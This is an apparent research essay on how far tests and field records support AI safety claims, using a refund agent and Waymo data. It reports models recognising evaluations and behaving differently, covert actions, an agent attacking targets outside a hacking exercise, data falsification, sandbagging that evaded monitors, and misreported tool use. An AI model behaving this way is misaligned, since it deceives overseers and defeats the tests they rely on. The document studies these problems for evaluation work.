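A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. The refund agent might refuse every request for more than $100, and the payment software might reject any single refund above that amount without a manager's code. A fraudster could still get $900 by requesting nine refunds of $100. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies.

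Finally, auditors may inspect the wrong security boundary. A supplier can protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring while keeping the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

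Their remedy, an audit of the whole company, would usually be excessive for a claim about one refund agent. But the shop does need evidence about the exact version it is buying, with its parts connected as they will be in use.

### Evidence with an expiry date

A test result that was correct when recorded can later become misleading. Srivastava proposes recording each piece of evidence with the configuration it came from, its review and expiry dates, and the components it depends on. When a component changes, only the evidence that depends on it lapses.

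If the supplier updates the refund agent's model, the test of 200 requests no longer counts as evidence. A test showing that the payment software rejects large refunds without a code still counts, because its result never depended on the model. If the shop lets the agent issue gift cards, both results remain accurate records, but customers now have an untested way to get money out.

The method's weak point is its list of dependencies. If the supplier forgets to list a component, evidence will stay in force after a change to that component should have invalidated it. A fixed expiry date limits the damage from such mistakes. Like Srivastava's grades of independence, the method is still untested.

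A model's name isn't enough to identify its configuration. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation may have come from updates to the models' standing instructions, which a buyer who checked only the model's name would have missed.

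### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. The most direct way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the answers as in the studies of Epic's sepsis model, where guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

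*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. It selected questions separately for each model, because a question that works well on one may work badly on another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The transcripts differ from those of 2025, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

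These scores have weaknesses. Differences in which model wrote the real transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in answers, and every judge found Claude's conversations more like real use than other models'. Asking about tests may also lead a model to consider a possibility it would otherwise have missed. This won't affect the score if it makes test and real transcripts seem more test-like to the same degree, but Li and colleagues can't be sure that it does. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, which assumes that models answer honestly.

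Tests can differ greatly from real use. Williams and colleagues had one copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether another copy's conversations were tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

A second method is to search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the lower of these settings. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more signs of evaluation awareness, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.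 He concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume future Astra models will always recognise tests. The trend is clearly upwards, but a comparison of two versions can't support a conclusion that strong.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public and found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished prompts about real users from prompts about AI evaluators. In every model, at the best layer, this pattern also separated real conversations from test questions, with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions contained no sign that the model recognised a test. The strength of the pattern also did not predict which answers would mention a test.

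The internal pattern might partly reflect differences in style between the two sets of prompts. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention it. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one of Anthropic's models because the model talked about being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

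### What happens when a model's belief changes

Recognizing a test undermines the result only if it changes how the model behaves. Researchers can check this by interfering with the recognition and observing whether the behavior changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which openly remarked on being tested, or refused to answer, in about 13% of test conversations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic identified internal patterns for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" and suppressed them while the model ran. The model then mentioned tests much less often and sometimes misbehaved more.

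This is better evidence than a correlation, because Anthropic changed the model's internal state and kept the scenarios the same. But the suppressed patterns may have done more than represent that a test was under way, so suppressing them could have caused some of the extra misbehaviour in another way. Even with them suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that the good behaviour was not an attempt to deceive, and that recognising a test may simply have reminded the model of its ethical principles. The reason makes little difference to a buyer if the good behaviour depends on the model recognising a test.

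Training can improve a model's test scores while also making it more aware that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI reported that training its o3 model to reason about a rule against scheming cut covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that greater awareness might have distorted the result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which worked on the study, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of this training at least doubled evaluation awareness. That increase probably doesn't explain the whole drop. For example, if the model had gone from recognising 20% of tests to 40%, and misbehaved only when it didn't recognise a test, covert actions would have fallen by a quarter, not 97%. Awareness could explain more of the drop if the model also recognised tests without saying so.

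Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the world might be simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. The institute couldn't tell whether Astra would also have attacked targets it believed were real.

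### What a clean score is worth

The more often the bad refund agent recognizes test requests, the weaker a clean test is as evidence. The table below uses the earlier failure rates (1 in 100 for the bad agent, 1 in 10,000 for the good one). It assumes that the bad agent recognizes each test request independently of the others and never fails on the ones it recognizes.

| Share of test requests the bad agent recognises | Likelihood ratio of 200 clean requests | Confidence in the good agent, starting from even odds |
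|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 88% |
| 5% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 50% |

At 99% accuracy, the bad agent fails 1 in 10,000 test requests, the same rate as the good agent, so the test can't distinguish them however many requests it includes. GPT-5.2 labelled conventional tests about that accurately, but only when asked, and nothing suggests that it behaves well only in tests. The last row is therefore a worst case, but a developer still needs to rule it out before relying on a clean score.

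Apollo found that Astra had falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But given the high awareness and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0%. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation was contrived and that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it.

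That objection is only partly convincing. OpenAI found that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was impossible on purpose, and a model can wonder about that without noticing the trap. The UK institute's result is stronger evidence against treating the 0% as a general property of the model, because Astra went beyond its limits in a different exercise of the same general kind. OpenAI later added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

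When a test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a model that recognises the test could do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so in ways that escaped monitors designed to catch this. Astra was following instructions, so the finding doesn't show that it is inclined to underperform. But it does make a low score from Astra on a dangerous task weaker evidence than the same score from a model that couldn't hide its skill.

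### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to take test inputs from real use instead of writing them. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release.

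These tests were much harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. For the bad refund agent, lowering recognition from 99% to 5% would raise the likelihood ratio of a clean test from 1.0 to 6.6.

Williams and colleagues also checked the forecasts against real use across several releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests made from prompts that had caused trouble in the past got 7 right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

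The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service. If the software had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this study, getting the tools and environment right mattered more than having the latest conversations.

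An independent laboratory could use the method to get a rough estimate without any private records, at least for chat. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

Agents are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate an agent's tool replies. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The judge picked it only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% once the simulator could use the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to real services.

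In a later simulation of 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, the judge picked Astra's simulated work 42.6% of the time. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI trusts the judge's figure more because several different models produced the original work. This is a fair point, since awareness differs between models. GPT-5.6 Sol showed it in only 2.8% of the same simulated tasks. But the model in a simulation may recognize it even when the judge can't. Comparing Astra's simulated work with its own real work would be a better check.

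The simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra had 53% fewer. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage here, though awareness that the models didn't mention might. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish awareness scores beside all their safety results, so that readers can make this kind of comparison.

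### Written biology tests and a real laboratory

When a claim is about what people can do with an AI system, the users and the physical setting matter more than the model's awareness. A common fear is that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons, and written tests gave reasons to worry. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite a finding that one leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. In their own study, novices worked on written and computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Only 10 people did the written tasks, and only 47 did the computer-based ones.

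*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 people access to AI and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block content about dangerous biology.

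Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on some parts, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

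Several things could explain the gap between the written and practical results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching. Zhang and colleagues found that even on written tasks, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

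The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it may sound, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI doubled the odds, the trial would have found no significant effect 64% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, which would move someone from even odds to 60% confidence that AI made no difference. The evidence against a tripling of the odds is stronger, with a ratio of about 3.5.

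The trial was also unrealistic in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. They had one four-hour lesson in using AI, so people with more practice might have got more help. The models tested are also well over a year old, so the result isn't evidence about a model from December 2026 unless someone can show that the newer model gives novices no more practical help than they did.

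The written tests measured the models' knowledge of biology. A high score was poor evidence that a novice would succeed in the lab with a model's help, because lab work also takes skills that the tests left out. A very low score would have been more informative, since a model with little knowledge of biology is unlikely to be much help to anyone.

### When tests should be unrealistic

The most realistic place to test an agent is the live system. Williams and colleagues rejected live testing for unreleased models because a model that leaks data or damages files during the test causes the harm the test was meant to predict. Tests in simulated environments can also cause real harm, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when agents in a supposedly isolated test attacked a real company. Copies of the data, read-only access and low spending limits reduce the danger but make the test somewhat less realistic.

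Ordinary use is also a poor test of rare events. If determined fraudsters send 1 in 5,000 of the shop's large refund requests, a random sample of 200 of those requests has only a 4% chance of including one of theirs. Testers posing as fraudsters can test 200 such requests in an afternoon. For this reason, OpenAI makes some of its tests difficult and warns that their failure rates don't represent normal use.

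Testing an unusual situation can still help to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use if testers know how often that situation arises. Suppose the fraudsters succeed in half of their attempts and honest customers never get an improper refund. If fraudsters make 1 in 5,000 requests, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, within the supplier's limit of 1 in 1,000. But if word of their success spreads and their share of requests rises to 1 in 500, the rate reaches the limit without any change to the agent. The shop therefore needs both a stress test to find the weakness and records of real requests to see how often people try to exploit it.

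### Deciding whether a difference matters

No test will match real use completely, so testers need a way to separate the differences that threaten a claim from those that don't.

1. **List the differences.** Start from the exact claim and compare the test with real use, part by part: the configured system, inputs, tools, users, adversaries, length and stakes.
2. **Look for a route to the harm.** For each difference, describe how it could change the number of bad outcomes. If nobody who knows the system can think of a way, write the difference down and move on.
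3. **Work out the direction.** If the test was harder than real use, a clean result still supports the claim, but a failure may not count against it. If the test was easier, a failure counts and a clean result may not.
4. **Check whether the difference gives the test away.** Ask the model to sort test and real transcripts, and search its reasoning for remarks about tests. A model that never mentions tests may still recognise them.
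5. **Measure the effect.** Change that one part, run the test again and compare the results. After release, compare the forecast with what happens in real use.
6. **Compare the effect with the margin.** If the test supports a rate of 1 in 5,000 and the claim allows 1 in 1,000, a difference that might double the rate doesn't matter much. One that might multiply it by ten does.
7. **Deal with what remains.** Narrow the claim, for example to requests without photos, or add a check outside the model. If neither is possible, call the claim unresolved.
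8. **Set an expiry date.** Record the versions of everything in the test and name the changes that would require a new one.

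## How much clean testing or trouble-free use supports a claim of low risk?

Suppose an outside laboratory sent the refund agent 200 realistic over-limit requests without the agent detecting the test, and the agent made no unapproved payments. The supplier claims that at most 1 in 1,000 such requests leads to an unapproved payment. Even this well-run test can't support that claim, because an agent that made unapproved payments on 5 in 1,000 requests would still pass it 37% of the time.

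### The bound after zero failures

If an agent wrongly pays in a fraction *p* of requests, and the requests are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually look for the failure rate that would make a clean run a 1-in-20 event:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An agent with a failure rate above *p* would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most *p*. The probability that the agent meets the limit also depends on what the buyer knew beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

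For 200 requests the bound is about 1 in 67, which is 15 times the supplier's limit. Srivastava gives the number of clean trials needed for three common limits: 29 for 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

An agent that fails 1 time in 2,000, half the promised rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 2,995 requests without a failure. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but then they need about 4,740 requests.

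The limit on the failure rate also has to be set before the test, because every clean run supports some limit. Otherwise, a supplier with 25 clean trials could say afterwards that its limit had always been 1 in 8, and pass. In Srivastava's invented example, the limit was 1 in 10 from the start, so 25 forced refund attempts with no failure left the claim unresolved. Supporting it took a retest with 60 attempts.

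A repair restarts the count of failure-free requests. If the agent fails on request 2,000, and the supplier fixes it and continues testing to request 2,995, the repaired agent has passed only 995 requests. That supports an upper limit of about 1 in 330 on its failure rate.

### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes accurate grading, independent trials, cases that represent real use and a system that stays the same, but each of these assumptions can fail with language models.

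Another model often does the grading. If it misses 40% of failures, the testers see failures at a rate of 0.6*p*, and the equation becomes (1 − 0.6*p*)^2,995 = 0.05. The bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 600, and the testers would need about 5,000 clean requests to get back to 1 in 1,000. This correction works only if the grader misses failures at random. If it misses every case in which the agent splits a large refund into small ones, no number of requests will reveal those failures. Testers can check a grader by planting failures. If it catches 29 out of 29, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 10 failures of that kind.

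Test cases that resemble one another are not independent. If a program generates 3,000 requests by rewording 50 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 50 trials, which support an upper limit of only 1 in 17 on the failure rate. Random sampling from a large pool of real requests largely solves this problem.

The other two assumptions are harder to justify. Fraudsters change their requests once they learn what works, so a past sample may not represent future customers. The supplier may also update the model, and the old results would then no longer apply. And if the agent can recognise a test, even accurately graded requests drawn at random from real use are weak evidence of how it will behave in the shop.

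### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

For some systems the tolerable failure rate is far below 1 in 1,000. An often-quoted target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why testers cannot reach such numbers by watching a system work. Suppose software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it. Under their model of an ignorant observer, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

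*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take about 114 years to accumulate those hours.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, testers had to run the software almost 12 times as long to make the average time between failures 3.7 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

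Engineers in other fields can often avoid such long tests. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, so they can test it under more stress than it will face in use and leave a safety margin. Software has no comparable margin because it fails on particular combinations of events, which may look no more stressful than others.

The argument concerns what people can show about a system before they use it. Very reliable software does exist. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but the evidence for their reliability came from years of use in many copies.

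The lowest failure rate that testing can justify depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected some later writers' interpretation of the paper, that nobody can ever justify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. In such tests, doubts about the test equipment and the grader matter more than the number of trials.

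A language model developer can run a million test conversations, but has to trust an automated grader to read them. Direct testing also can't practically support some claims. If people send a model a billion queries a day, a harm that occurs once in a billion queries happens about once a day. To support a claim that the harm is no more frequent than that, a developer would need three billion clean, correctly graded trials.

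### Learning more from each test query

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed on each query. A query that the model answers safely once may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each query and used the ten highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

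They rely on a regularity in extreme values. If *p* is the failure probability of the worst query in a set, then −log *p* tends to shrink by the same fraction each time the set grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 refund requests succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time, so −log *p* has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will succeed about 5% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. The shop gets a warning even if no test request has produced a bad payment.

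When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A tenfold error is large if the limit is close, but forecasts this accurate may be good enough to tell a remote danger from an imminent one.

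The researchers assumed that queries after release would come from the same source as the test queries, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that took little computation. The largest simulated release had 500,000 queries, so extending the trend to billions is still a guess.

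Other methods make failures easier to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweighting the results to fit the real one. With 500 samples, this can estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. If failures are that rare, 500 ordinary samples would contain none 95% of the time. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need a second model. They monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and take more samples from unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

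These methods require fewer samples, but the other assumptions still apply. They also require more than black-box access, so an outside laboratory would depend on the developer's cooperation.

### Prior knowledge and separate barriers

Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer knows only the test result, but a real buyer may also know that the supplier has built similar agents before. If ten earlier products all met their limits, and the buyer had no opinion before that, the chance that the next one will meet its limits is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. This is useful, but it leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new agent will not meet its limits, and it assumes that the new agent is like the old ones.

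Knowledge of the design can reduce the number of trials needed. An unapproved payment requires the model to attempt one and the payment software to let it through, and testers can check these steps separately. Twenty-nine requests without an attempt support an upper limit of 1 in 10 on the model's rate of attempts, and 299 forced attempts without a payment support a limit of 1 in 100 on the software's failure rate. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 1,000, with 328 trials instead of 2,995. The confidence that both limits hold is at least 90%, slightly less than before.

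The saving disappears if the forced attempts don't resemble the ones the model would make. Testers also can't multiply the failure rates of two safeguards unless the failures are independent. Srivastava notes that if one safeguard fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, both may fail together up to 10% of the time, compared with 2% if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using several of them helped less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

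Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour give very low confidence in a language model. They think a critical system needs a different kind of design, and suggest putting a simpler, well-understood check around the model. For the refund agent, the payment software is such a check. A check is much harder to build for a model that gives medical advice, because no short rule separates good advice from bad.

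### Why confidence falls as claims multiply

Barrett and colleagues studied a seven-part fragment of a safety case meant to show that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer had to notice every new kind of attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within another. Each of these three claims came with a supporting claim about its evidence, and the seventh part linked them all. Each part needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall.

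Overall confidence falls because the conclusion fails if any one component fails. Using example values, Barrett and colleagues multiplied their confidence in each component and got 20% for the whole fragment. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from 100%, gave zero.

The methods give different results because they make different assumptions about how the doubts are connected. With seven components at 95% each, multiplying gives 70%, while adding up the doubts leaves 65%. But if all seven depend on the same team and budget, they may succeed or fail together, and the true figure could be as high as 95%. Someone who doesn't know how the doubts are connected can only say the figure is between 65% and 95%.

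A developer who lists 20 necessary claims gets a lower number from this arithmetic than one who lists three, but the doubts exist whether or not the claims are listed, and the shorter argument may have left some out. For example, the zero-failure bound depends on four assumptions. A buyer who is 95% sure of each, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only 81% sure that all four hold, however many clean trials the supplier reports.

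Several arguments for the same conclusion can leave less doubt than one. Suppose the test results and a review of the payment code each leave a 10% chance that the claim is false for a reason the other would catch. The claim then fails only if both mislead the buyer, which has a 1% chance if their errors are independent. If the testers and the reviewers both examined last month's version, they share an error and the second argument adds much less.

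### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Driverless cars are the best example of this arithmetic applied to real use, because people count both the miles and the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. There were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles that Americans drove.

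| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the 3/*n* rule again. The last row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars, at least where deaths were concerned. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

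### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo calculated that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. It calculated reductions of 95% (55 crashes) for crashes with a serious injury or a death, 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% for those involving cyclists and 82% for those involving motorcyclists.

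These percentages imply about three serious crashes where Waymo expected 58. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, even though three is a small number. If Waymo was lucky and the typical number was nine, that would still be 84% fewer than expected. The result therefore depends mainly on whether 58 was the right number to expect.

Waymo calculated that number itself. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the company used police data from the areas where its cars operate, adjusted for location and road type, and left out freeways. It also applied a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. That correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about three quarters.

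Other differences are harder to remove. The comparison can't fully account for the time of day, and the cars operate where it hardly ever snows. They often drive between trips with nobody inside who could be hurt. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with ordinary traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers. They think the figures mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. This matters to anyone who claims that the software drives better than an attentive person in an equally good car, but less to a city that wants to know whether these taxis hurt fewer people than the traffic they replace.

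An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, supports the general result. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024, less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's analysis, so it can't confirm the result for the rest. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human one. The institute's president, David Harkey, also warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

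Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even if there had been no deaths, the distance would have been just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers. The record includes at least one death. *Data*, a tucson.com article on Waymo's Phoenix service, describes a motorcyclist who hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was struck by another driver.

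### What the freeway suspension and recalls add

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service because its cars had trouble with construction sites. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published that month, reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. The company says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

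None of this contradicts the 82%. The November incidents came after the analysis ended, on roads it had excluded, and without a collision they wouldn't have added to its injury counts anyway. But the record supports Waymo's safety only on city streets in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, not on freeways. The second suspension also suggests that whatever Waymo changed after May had not solved the problem with construction sites. The millions of miles that the cars drove before a repair are poor evidence that it works, so the repair needs its own evidence.

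### What field records miss

Real use avoids many weaknesses of a test because the customers, tools and money are real, and problems turn up that nobody thought to test for. But harm enters the record only if somebody notices and reports it. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that police records miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The record also depends on what counts as a crash. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars were in 797 crashes in six months under a federal rule that counts any physical contact. The tucson.com article says that 43% of the company's collisions changed a car's speed by less than one mile an hour.

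An online shop can make the same mistakes with its refund agent. Suppose it handles 20,000 over-limit requests in a year and finds no bad payments in its accounts. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on the rate of bad payments, well below the rate the supplier promised. But if the shop's accountants would notice only a quarter of bad payments, the bound rises to about 1 in 1,700. If the supplier also replaced the model a month ago, only about 1,670 of the requests went to the present agent, so the bound rises to about 1 in 140 and the year's record no longer supports the supplier's claim.

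Years of separate, minor crashes in a field record also provide little evidence about the risk of many cars failing at once. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but one faulty update can reach all of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars overnight.

A company can limit the harm while it gathers evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, and rules that change as the results come in. In Srivastava's example, the refund agent handles 5% of customer requests for the first 30 days, and payment software blocks large refunds. The shop can count the blocked attempts, which will give it far more data than the rare payments that get through. This works because the shop can survive a few bad refunds. If the harm is a mass-casualty attack, even one failure in the pilot is too many, so the evidence for safety has to come from before release.

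## Can an outsider reconstruct what the system did from input to output?

Suppose the shop's accountant finds a $900 refund on last month's bank statement, and no manager remembers approving it. The shop had counted no bad payments that month, so its record of trouble-free use may be wrong. To find out whether the agent broke the rules, someone has to work from whatever records the agent left.

An outsider could try to do three things. Recovering a decision means working out from the records what happened and who allowed it. Replaying it means running the recorded decision again, under the same conditions or with something deliberately changed. Explaining it means finding out why the model produced that decision, which is harder, partly because the reasoning text a model writes may not reflect the actual cause. An auditor can often do without the explanation, just as a bank can establish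 who withdrew money without knowing what they wanted it for.

### One refund, entry by entry

A usable trace of the $900 refund would have at least eight entries.

| Entry | What it contains for this refund | What an auditor can't decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's messages and the attached receipt | Whether the customer asked for $900, and whether the attachment hid instructions to the agent |
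| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions on that day | Whether the agent disobeyed its instructions or followed bad ones |
| Model version | The exact model and its settings | Whether earlier test results apply to this decision |
| Retrieved data | The order record and refund policy as the agent received them | Whether the agent misread the order or the order record was wrong |
| Tool call and arguments | A request to the payment software for $900 on a particular order | Whether the agent requested one payment of $900 or nine of $100 |
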